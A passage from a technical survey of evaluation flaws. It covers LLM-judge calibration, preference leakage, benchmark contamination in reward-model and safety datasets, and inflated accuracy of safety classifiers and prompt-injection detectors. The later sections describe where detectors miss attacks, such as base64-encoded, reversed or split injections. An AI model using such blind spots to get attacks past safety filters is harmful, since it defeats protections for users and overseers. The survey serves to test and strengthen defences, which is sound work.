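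$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here θ is the true share of responses that deserve a pass, and *p* is the share the judge passes. The sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of deserving responses the judge passes, and the specificity, $q_0$, is the share of undeserving responses it fails. Therefore $p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$, and solving for θ gives the correction.

Suppose a pass means that the response is safe, and the judge has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. If 50% of a model's responses are safe, the judge correctly passes 45% of all responses and wrongly passes another 15%. The measured rate is therefore 60%, and the formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5. The same judge understates any true rate above 75%. A model with 95% safe responses would score 87%, so the judge makes this model and the first look more alike than they are.

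The correction depends entirely on the human labels in the calibration sample. If someone copied them from the judge's verdicts, the judge appears to make no mistakes. Both $q_0$ and $q_1$ come out as 1, and the formula returns the uncorrected 60%. If only 40% of the labels in a random calibration sample are copies, the formula gives 54%, so 40% of the original error remains.

Copied calibration labels also make the corrected figure look more precise than it is. With 100 independent human labels of each kind and a very large test set, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 41% to 59%. If the labels are copied, the interval narrows to about 59% to 62% and excludes the true rate. A reader who saw that narrow interval would have no reason to doubt the corrected figure.

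The formula also assumes that each response has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters often find more than one label reasonable, for example when the toxicity of a comment depends on its cultural context. When they used five commercial models to judge toxicity, standard validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. Evaluators who force raters to choose one answer can therefore select the wrong judge, even when the human labels are independent.

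### Errors that judges and reference labels share

Two sources of labels can repeat each other's mistakes without any copying. Suppose a judge model and a set of yes-or-no reference labels are each correct 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

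$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If ρ is 0.5 in this example, both sources are wrong on 12% of items and both are right on 72%. Agreement rises to 84%, and on balanced data kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.68. Neither source has become more accurate, but they now agree more often than either is right.

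Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

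Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some agreement beyond random choice is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the reference answers could also add to the correlation. If a reference answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as making the same error. But shared errors still matter for evaluation, whatever their cause.

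Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the reference answers and scored other models against them. This judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A judge's specificity can therefore differ from one tested model to another, so Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model it scores.

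Reference labels can come from language models too. RewardBench 2 takes some of its labels from models, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on factual accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the older RewardBench instead, because testing judges against labels from their own model families would have been circular.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model on responses written by an existing one. If the existing model or a closely related one later acts as the judge, it may favour the new model for having learned its style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

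GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B responded to 30,000 prompts, and each model's responses were used to train "student" versions of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The three original models then acted as judges, comparing the students' answers in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. For each student in a pair, it calculates how far the student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If each student won 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, the score would be 20%.

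| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. The measure compares judges only with each other, so the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama do not prove that these judges were unbiased. If both rated the same stylistic features highly, both would favour the same student and the score would stay close to zero.

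Further tests with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair varied the relationship between the teacher and the judge. The score was 23.6% when they were the same model, 19% to 22% when the teacher had been trained on the judge's output, 8.9% when they belonged to the same series of models, and 2.8% when they came from the same company but different series. Changing the training method so that the teachers only chose between pairs of responses written by the student lowered the score to 5.2%.

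The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer's source is a poor check. A small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82.4% of the time, which suggests the teachers had left a recognisable style in the answers. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove this style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

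The experiments measured preferences between general chatbot answers, so the percentages do not apply to refusal rates. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones. Judgements about whether a response is harmful are often subjective, so some leakage is plausible when a safety judge is related to the source of a model's training data.

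### Panels of judge models

Evaluators sometimes combine the votes of several judge models, hoping their errors will cancel out. Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the reference.

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The effective sample size formula for repeated test items also applies to judges, and gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same average correlation, adding judges could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%.

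All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. People disagree on many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But even where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

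Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli found that the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different families, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest pair. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, errors had a correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The differences are small because two judges that are often wrong will accept many of the same false claims even if their errors are unrelated,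 so a more accurate judge may help more than one from a different company.

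## Test items that reach training through derived datasets

Developers usually build training sets by merging public datasets, filtering and rewording them, and having language models generate more text. A test item that enters at any of these steps can pass through several datasets before someone trains on it, and by then the file may contain nothing that links the item to a benchmark.

### How the origin of a test item disappears

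Test items often enter training data through collections of real chatbot conversations, probably because people paste benchmark questions into chatbots. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open language models, compared public training sets with the benchmarks chosen for its evaluations. It found 18.3% of the items in AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, in OpenAssistant 2, a public set of conversations. It expected similar overlaps in ShareGPT, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, which record how people use commercial models. Anyone who builds a new dataset from these logs also copies any test items in them.

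Rewording and translation then hide test items from searches for matching text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a search of a safety filter's training data for text from its developers' benchmarks. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It was 0.07% for an English set translated from the same original items. The training data contained many of the attacks in the English test, but in another language. Some developers now look for shared meaning as well as shared words. NVIDIA's procedure for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds a check for embedding similarity and sends suspicious pairs to a judge model.

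A dataset's history is hardest to trace when a language model generates the data. A model that memorised a test item during training may reproduce it when asked for new prompts. The new dataset's documented history then does not include the benchmark, because the only connection is through the generating model's training data, which its developer may never have published. The best-documented suspected case involves RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

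### What a reward model does

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response, and developers use these scores to train other language models. It learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that response $y_1$ is better than response $y_2$ to prompt $x$:

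$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The probability is 73% if the first response scores one point higher than the second, and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the model to make the preferred responses in its data as probable as possible.

Mistakes in a reward model can spread to every model trained with it. If the reward model scores a helpful answer to a bomb-making request above a refusal, training will push the language model towards answering. The original RewardBench therefore included refusals among its tests. Each item had two responses, and a reward model passed if it scored the better one higher.

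### From Llama 3.1 405B to Skywork's preference data

In September 2024, Skywork AI released 81,973 preference pairs and the reward models it had trained on them. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) reports that by October these models ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard. The company had used only public data, partly so that others could inspect it. Of the pairs, 27,785 (34%) came from the Magpie-Ultra dataset.

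Magpie-Ultra began with Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, a large open-weight model from Meta. The Magpie method gives a model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The model continues the text by inventing a message, without a human-supplied topic or example, and then answers it. For each of these prompts, a separate reward model scored five responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected responses.

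Skywork's researchers kept the highest-scoring 30% of the Magpie pairs in mathematics and in coding, and 10% of the rest. They merged these with other public data and trained their reward models on the result. The merged file has a source field that identifies a pair as coming from Magpie-Ultra, but it records no earlier origin, so someone could follow every documented step without finding RewardBench.

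Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, found overlap between RewardBench prompts and Skywork's data. A search for shared runs of at least seven words returned 673 matches. Lambert, who had not expected contamination in a Magpie dataset, published the details online as natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
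|---|---|
| Programming, in six languages | 297 |
| Mathematics | 233 |
| LLMBar, a test of instruction following | 36 |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | 32 |
| AlpacaEval | 32 |
| Refusals of offensive requests | 31 |
| MT-Bench | 10 |
| XSTest, requests that a model should refuse | 2 |
| Total | 673 |

### How strong the evidence of copying is

Lambert's list gives no subset sizes, so the 32 and 31 matches in the two main refusal subsets do not show what share of either was affected. The total of 673 may also count some prompts more than once, because Lambert's script searched six parts of Skywork's data separately and recorded the best match in each. A RewardBench prompt that matched in two parts would count twice. The programming matches are probably less varied than their number implies, since each of the six languages has between 44 and 53, which suggests that roughly the same 50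 problems matched in every language.

A shared run of seven words is weak proof of copying. Two different programming exercises could both begin by asking for a function that takes a list of integers and returns their sum or their maximum, and that opening alone would count as a match. Longer runs are much stronger evidence. The script's overlap score counts every shared run of 7 to 13 words, so an unbroken shared passage of $L$ words, where $L$ is at least 13, scores

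$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1) = 7L-63$$

if no run repeats. Lambert's three published examples score 294, 350 and 2,128, which correspond to passages of 51, 59 and 313 words. (The script ignores one-letter words.) Nobody would write these by coincidence. But a pair with only seven words in common scores 1 and is also among the 673, and Lambert did not publish how many matches were that short.

Even when a prompt has definitely been copied, the direction of copying may be unclear. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained on some of the prompts and Llama had then reproduced them, but added that tracing each prompt's origin needed more work. Some of RewardBench's LLMBar prompts had come from Alpaca, a popular training set, so Llama could have learned those prompts without anyone using a benchmark for training.

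The refusal matches may have entered the training data by a different route. Lambert counted matches by RewardBench subset, not by Skywork source, so the counts do not show where these matches came from. The Magpie data consisted mostly of mathematics, code and general questions, but Skywork also included 6,709 pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset in which the preferred response to a harmful prompt is a refusal. If a RewardBench prompt matched one of these pairs, the reward model would have trained on both the prompt and the preference that the benchmark tests. A match in Magpie-Ultra would have helped the model less, because the script compared only prompts and the responses could have been quite different.

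### The cleaned data and the second RewardBench

Lambert released a copy of Skywork's data without the matching examples. Skywork then published its own cleaned version, v0.2, and retrained its reward models. Malik and colleagues later tested the original and retrained models on RewardBench 2, which uses mostly new prompts.

| | Gemma 27B, original | Gemma 27B, retrained | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, retrained |
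|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75.8 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics | 70.5 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 94.2 | 96.9 | 93.3 | 94.2 |

The original models scored slightly higher on average, so their ability to rank responses did not depend on having seen the old benchmark. The drops of about three points in mathematics are within the margin of error, since that section has only 183 prompts and a standard error of about 3.4 points. These results don't measure how much the overlap raised the original leaderboard scores. To estimate that, evaluators would have to compare both versions of each model on the overlapping RewardBench prompts and on the rest.

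The RewardBench leaderboard gained a flag for models known to have trained on the contaminated data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) objects that flagging gives developers a reason to hide their training data. Lambert's search was possible because Skywork had published its data, and a company that published nothing would have kept its place on the leaderboard without a flag. Wang proposes labelling every model by how much its developer discloses, and keeping some benchmarks private.

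RewardBench 2 addresses part of the problem. About 70% of its prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, whereas the first version reused prompts from existing evaluations. Because people paste benchmark questions into chatbots, Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty widely used evaluations and made sure none overlapped. This prevents a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 from tracking a language model's score on those evaluations merely because they share questions. It does not rule out overlap with reward models' training data, which was the problem in the Skywork case.

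The safety section of RewardBench 2 benefits least from the new prompts because its 450 items, about a quarter of the benchmark, use prompts from an existing dataset called CoCoNot. All of RewardBench 2 is now also public, so its items can enter later training sets by the same routes.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The new questions are harder, and most have four responses to choose from instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%, so the gap doesn't measure past contamination.

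### Wang's test of a later Skywork model

Skywork released a second generation of reward models in 2025. The best one, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million preference pairs, outscored earlier reward models on all seven benchmarks in Skywork's report. Wang found this hard to believe, partly because results on some of those benchmarks barely correlate with one another. Skywork did not release the training data this time, so nobody could repeat Lambert's search.

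Wang looked for indirect evidence in July 2025, using 154 items from JudgeBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct response of two. These items contain multiple-choice questions that end with an odd instruction to write the chosen letter five times in a row. The instruction helps software extract the answer but does not affect which response is correct. Wang removed the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its chosen answer once, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

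| Skywork reward model | Fall in points | Original score | Score without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation, Llama, 40 million pairs | 13.6 | 80.5 | 66.9 |
| Second generation, Qwen3 | 5.9 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| First generation, Llama, cleaned data (v0.2) | 5.8 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| First generation, Llama, original data (v0.1) | 5.5 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| Second generation, Llama, standard v2 | 4.6 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

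The top model's score fell by a net 21 items, compared with seven to nine for the others. It had led the standard v2 model by 5.8 points and now trailed it by 3.2. It had apparently learned something from the extra 14 million training pairs that worked only when the instruction and the repeated letters were present. This is overfitting, in which a model learns features of a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested.

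JudgeBench items in the training data would explain the result, but so would other data in the same format. A developer who generated preference pairs from different questions using the same instruction could produce the same weakness without copying any test items. Wang therefore describes the model as possibly, but not definitively, contaminated. The other models' scores also fell, though by less, which suggests that removing the instruction lowers scores somewhat by itself.

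Wang also considered whether the base model had contributed. Llama 3.1 8B is about a year older than Qwen3 8B, yet after training on the same preference data it scored 6.4 points higher on average across the seven benchmarks. Meta's training data for Llama may already have included some of the test material, or Llama may just be a better starting point for a reward model. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing that data.

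### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a consortium of German research institutions and companies confirmed that Soofi S, a German-English language model it built with government funding, had trained on reworded test questions. The questions came from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and included those in its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond.

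The test questions had entered the training data through QA-base, a dataset the team made by rewording questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. Benchmarks often publish separate training and test questions, and QA-base was supposed to contain only the training questions. Other developers also train on benchmark training questions, so including them was not itself a mistake.

GPQA has no training questions, but its makers published the whole test as one file, which the hosting site Hugging Face labelled "train" by default. The software that built the QA-base dataset selected files by label, so it treated the test as training material, and a language model then reworded it. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, traced the error after outsiders found it in the published dataset and reported it. The team accepted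 that it had been responsible for checking the label.

The team tracked the model's benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in the stage where it appeared. Over that stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 11.1 points. This gain did not stand out because other scores also rose, by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 9.0 points on science and mathematics questions from another benchmark. Because these scores rose too, nobody can say how much of the GPQA gain came from the reworded questions and how much from real improvement.

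A wider check found the same labelling error for three more benchmarks in QA-base: TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test used in several safety suites; BLiMP, a grammar test; and the Inverse Scaling tasks, which test for abilities that get worse as models grow. The team had not published scores for them, but it disclosed the error so that nobody who tested Soofi S on these benchmarks would mistake exposure to the test items for ability.

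Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA Diamond scores in both languages, recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison, and released a corrected QA-base. They replaced selection by label with an approved list based on each dataset's original publication, and began searching final training data for word sequences from their benchmarks. The approved list removes the cause of this error. The word search is a weaker safeguard because the leaked questions were reworded and partly in German, and the HiveTraceGuard-Pro figures show how completely translation can hide an overlap.

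Correcting the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Soofi-Project's model card, *Soofi S Base*, presents the model as a starting point for further training and lists several versions built from it. Any version that starts from the affected weights inherits the exposure to GPQA and TruthfulQA, even if all later training data is clean.

### BeaverTails and its shared sources

Borrowing between safety datasets also brings test items into safety training data. BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses with safety labels, is used for both training and testing.

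Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a large overlap between training and test data in their own experiment. They tested whether the last text used in pretraining affects how well a model's refusals survive later training. One version of a small model finished pretraining on ordinary web text and another on a safety corpus, which drew on BeaverTails and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. They then measured refusals on three benchmarks, including BeaverTails.

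Of the 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts, 196 overlapped with the safety corpus, including 185 exact matches. Only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of 200 XSTest prompts overlapped. Chance resemblances between harmful requests should have appeared at similar rates in all three benchmarks, so the difference points to shared sources.

Lu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts from their main comparison. On the remaining prompts, the refusal rate fell 8.2 percentage points less during later training for the model that had finished on safety text than for the model that had finished on web text. With the overlapping prompts included, the advantage was 9.1 points. The two figures differ by about as much as results vary between training runs, so the main finding does not depend on the overlap.

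A benchmark can also share sources with a training set that doesn't include it. Some BeaverTails prompts come from Anthropic's red-team data, a collection of attempts to provoke harmful responses. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter for financial, medical and legal conversations on data that included prompts from HH-RLHF, a related Anthropic collection, and tested it partly on BeaverTails. Their list of training sources does not include BeaverTails, so only comparing the prompts themselves would show whether the training and test data overlap.

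Even if some prompts appear in both the training data and the BeaverTails test, the overlap may have helped the filter little. The test involves classifying responses as harmful or not, and Choi and colleagues had other language models write new responses to their training prompts. The filter could therefore have been trained on a test prompt but not on the response it later had to classify.

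## Safety classifiers tested on data from their training sources

A safety classifier can score too highly on test prompts that were not in its training data if they come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Developers use these classifiers to catch malicious prompts before a language model acts on them. Malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, prompt injections, and jailbreaks, which use tricks such as role-play to get past a model's refusals. Few datasets cover all three, so developers often pool several, add harmless text from other sources, and set aside a random part of the pool for testing.

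### How a classifier can learn the source of a prompt

Suppose a developer combines AdvBench's harmful requests with harmless emails from the Enron corpus. AdvBench prompts are short instructions, so a classifier can separate the two datasets by format without learning anything about harm. A random split puts examples from both datasets into the training and test sets, so the classifier can rely on format in the test too, and AdvBench's many near-duplicates make the test even easier. The classifier may then fail to flag a malicious email.

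The effect is strongest when a dataset is all malicious or all harmless, because recognizing the dataset is then enough to determine the label. The more evenly a dataset mixes the two, the less recognizing it helps predict the label.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested a linear probe, a classifier that scores a prompt using a language model's internal activity as it processes the prompt. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two datasets of attempts to extract a password, leaving 17 for most tests. Six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only harmless ones, and six contained both.

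The published counts imply that a rule using only each prompt's source dataset, and always predicting the more common label in that dataset, would be right about 90% of the time. A real classifier could come close to this rule because the datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. That classifier used a processed version of the model's internal activity. Its accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activity that the main probe used.

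### ROC AUC

A safety classifier usually gives each prompt a score and flags prompts above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and ROC AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt $x^+$ scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt $x^-$, with ties counting as half:

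$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's score. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is undefined for a dataset with only malicious or only harmless prompts. For those datasets, Fomin used accuracy at a score threshold of 0.5, which is the detection rate on a malicious dataset and the share of prompts let through on a harmless one.

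A rule that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97 on Fomin's collection. A classifier could therefore use only a prompt's source and still reach an AUC that most readers would find impressive.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, evaluators divide the pooled prompts at random into five parts and test on each part in turn, after training on the other four. Every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the prompts by source instead:

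1. Record which dataset each prompt came from.
2. Remove every prompt from one dataset.
3. Train a new classifier on all the other datasets.
4. Use it to score the prompts from the removed dataset.
5. Put that dataset back and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the others.
6. Report the result for each dataset, and a combined figure if one is needed.

With Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. It misranked about one pair of prompts in 250 in cross-validation and about one in 11 with datasets held out. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models, and the gap in AUC across all four ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

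Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on test prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when that whole dataset was left out.

| Dataset | Source seen in training | Source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
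| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset. The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so accuracy on it has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Large gaps appear not only on single-label datasets but also on jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, and qualifire, where 40% are.

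### Failed remedies and duplicate prompts

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probe generalise better, and none changed overall accuracy on held-out datasets by more than two points. Four changed how much weight each dataset, attack category or label had in training, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to a point. Training the probe against an adversary trained to identify each example's dataset added 0.4 points on average, but results for individual datasets varied widely between runs. On another model, Gemma 3 27B, deleting 22 features that were useful only when certain datasets were in the training data added 0.7 points.

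The most informative attempt removed the 16 directions in the model's internal activity that best identified which dataset an example came from. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised detection by 21 points on one dataset of malicious emails but lowered it by 34 points on a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. This suggests that removing the information that identifies a dataset also removes some of the information that helps to identify attacks.

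Fomin also checked for prompts that appeared in more than one dataset. Exact duplicates made up 10.5% of the collection, and all were harmless prompts shared between datasets that contained only harmless prompts. When one dataset is held out, the copies in the others stay in the training data, so leave-one-dataset-out testing does not eliminate this leak, contrary to what Fomin writes. The duplicates therefore help the probe in both tests and are unlikely to explain the gap. Fomin expects the gap to widen, if anything, without them.

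### How much of the gap is inflation

A held-out dataset may contain attacks the classifier has never seen, which would be harder to detect even if the classifier had learned nothing about sources. Mosscap, for example, supplies all the password-extraction attempts in the collection. Holding it out removes a whole type of attack from training, so its 20-point gap combines inflation with real difficulty. A similar problem affects *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), where the best of ten classifiers fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new prompts that Young had written to be more sophisticated.

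Holding out a dataset can also create a misleading pattern in the training data. Without Enron, most emails in Fomin's training data are attacks, which may be one reason the probe flagged 17% of Enron's harmless emails.

In other cases, leave-one-dataset-out testing is too lenient. Holding out AdvBench, for example, leaves similar requests from HarmBench in the training data. When Fomin held out both, detection of harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%.

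Another problem with the combined AUC of 0.912 is that it ranks scores from 17 separately trained probes against one another, and a score of 0.4 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so the scores were not on one scale. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes a related distortion. Removing test items with one label tilts the remaining training data towards the other label, and models tend to predict values close to their training average. On random data, where a fair test would give an AUC of 0.5, this reduced the average AUC to 0.23 for one common type of model. Removing mosscap lowers the malicious share of Fomin's training data from 47% to 41%. Fomin gave the two labels equal total weight in training, which should correct for much of this,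 but some of the fall from 0.996 may still come from combining the scores.

Fomin also found no specific set of shortcuts that accounts for the gap, and does not claim that shortcuts cause it. In a version of the probe built to be easier to interpret, 14 of the 50 most influential features depended heavily on a particular dataset being in the training data. Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

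### Evidence from harmless prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for shortcuts without using harder attacks. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, so each prompt's source determined its label. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%, which suggests that the task required little understanding of harm.

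GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt but kept its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o also changed the structure of the harmless prompts, the probes correctly let through 83% to 100% of them. The probes evidently reacted to the form of the prompts.

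This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy on new attacks. But two datasets are an extreme case. Fomin's probe was trained on many more, so it may rely less on form.

### A detector that scores 100% on a random split

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tests a detector separately on new wording and new types of attack. Akhi built 5,441 artificial prompts from templates and used them to train a small language model to detect prompt injection. The detector scored 100% on a random split. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training, it averaged 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% that a detector would get by flagging every prompt.

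The random split was very easy because 70.1% of its test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. But repeated wording does not explain most of the fall. In repeat runs of the harder test, the detector caught all 323 attacks of the types in its training data, even though the documents and attack sentences were new. Every attack it missed was of a type withheld from training. It caught 88% of attacks split into pieces but only 18% of those disguised by encodings such as base64 or reversed text.

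Akhi then added 24 examples of split and encoded attacks to the training data. Accuracy on a test that included the remaining attacks of these types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The gap between the random split and the harder test therefore came mostly from unfamiliar attack types. A random split cannot measure this effect because every type appears in training.

The 96.5% is also misleading, because all the split and encoded prompts in Akhi's dataset were malicious, so the detector could learn that any such prompt was an attack. Akhi checked this with new prompts, some of which carried harmless instructions in the same forms. The detector let through 92.0% of the harmless encoded prompts before the 24 examples were added, but only 9.3% afterwards. The original test could not show this problem because it contained no harmless prompts of this kind.

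Akhi also reports a test on real, human-written prompts from a prompt-injection dataset published by the company deepset. Deepset also publishes a detector trained on the dataset's training portion. On the test portion, this detector caught 59 of 60 injections and flagged none of 56 legitimate prompts. Akhi's detector and two from the company ProtectAI each caught fewer than half of the injections. On Akhi's own test, however, the deepset detector flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts. Akhi had written many of those prompts to resemble attacks, so the two tests were not equally difficult, but the detector's perfect record on legitimate prompts did not carry over to other data.

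Some developers now publish several kinds of test together. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated their company's detector with ordinary cross-validation, cross-validation that keeps near-duplicates in the same fold, and leave-one-dataset-out testing. They also compared the detector's existing predictions with randomly shuffled labels and took the chance-level result as evidence against leakage. That check cannot detect leakage, because any predictions will score at chance against shuffled labels. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels, which their software also supports, would be more informative.

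### COVID-19 scans and the Frankenstein datasets

Medical researchers had the same problem when they rushed to build models to detect COVID-19 in chest scans. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) examined 61 papers in detail and found that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

In 16 of the papers, the comparison group came from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could score well by distinguishing adults from children. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment that removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC of 0.92 or higher, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

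Some of the public collections were "Frankenstein datasets", Roberts and colleagues' term for datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one such collection did not realise that one of the datasets they were combining already contained another. In one paper, researchers reported testing on an external dataset without realising that it included both of the datasets they had trained on. Leave-one-dataset-out testing would not have caught this, because it separates sources by dataset name.

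*Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) combines four public collections and warns that, where patient identifiers are missing, images of the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets.

### Tissue slides from one cancer archive

Models that answer questions about whole-slide images (digital scans of tissue samples) depend heavily on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Its file names contain codes for the hospital, patient and slide, so *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) could trace images across datasets released by different teams.

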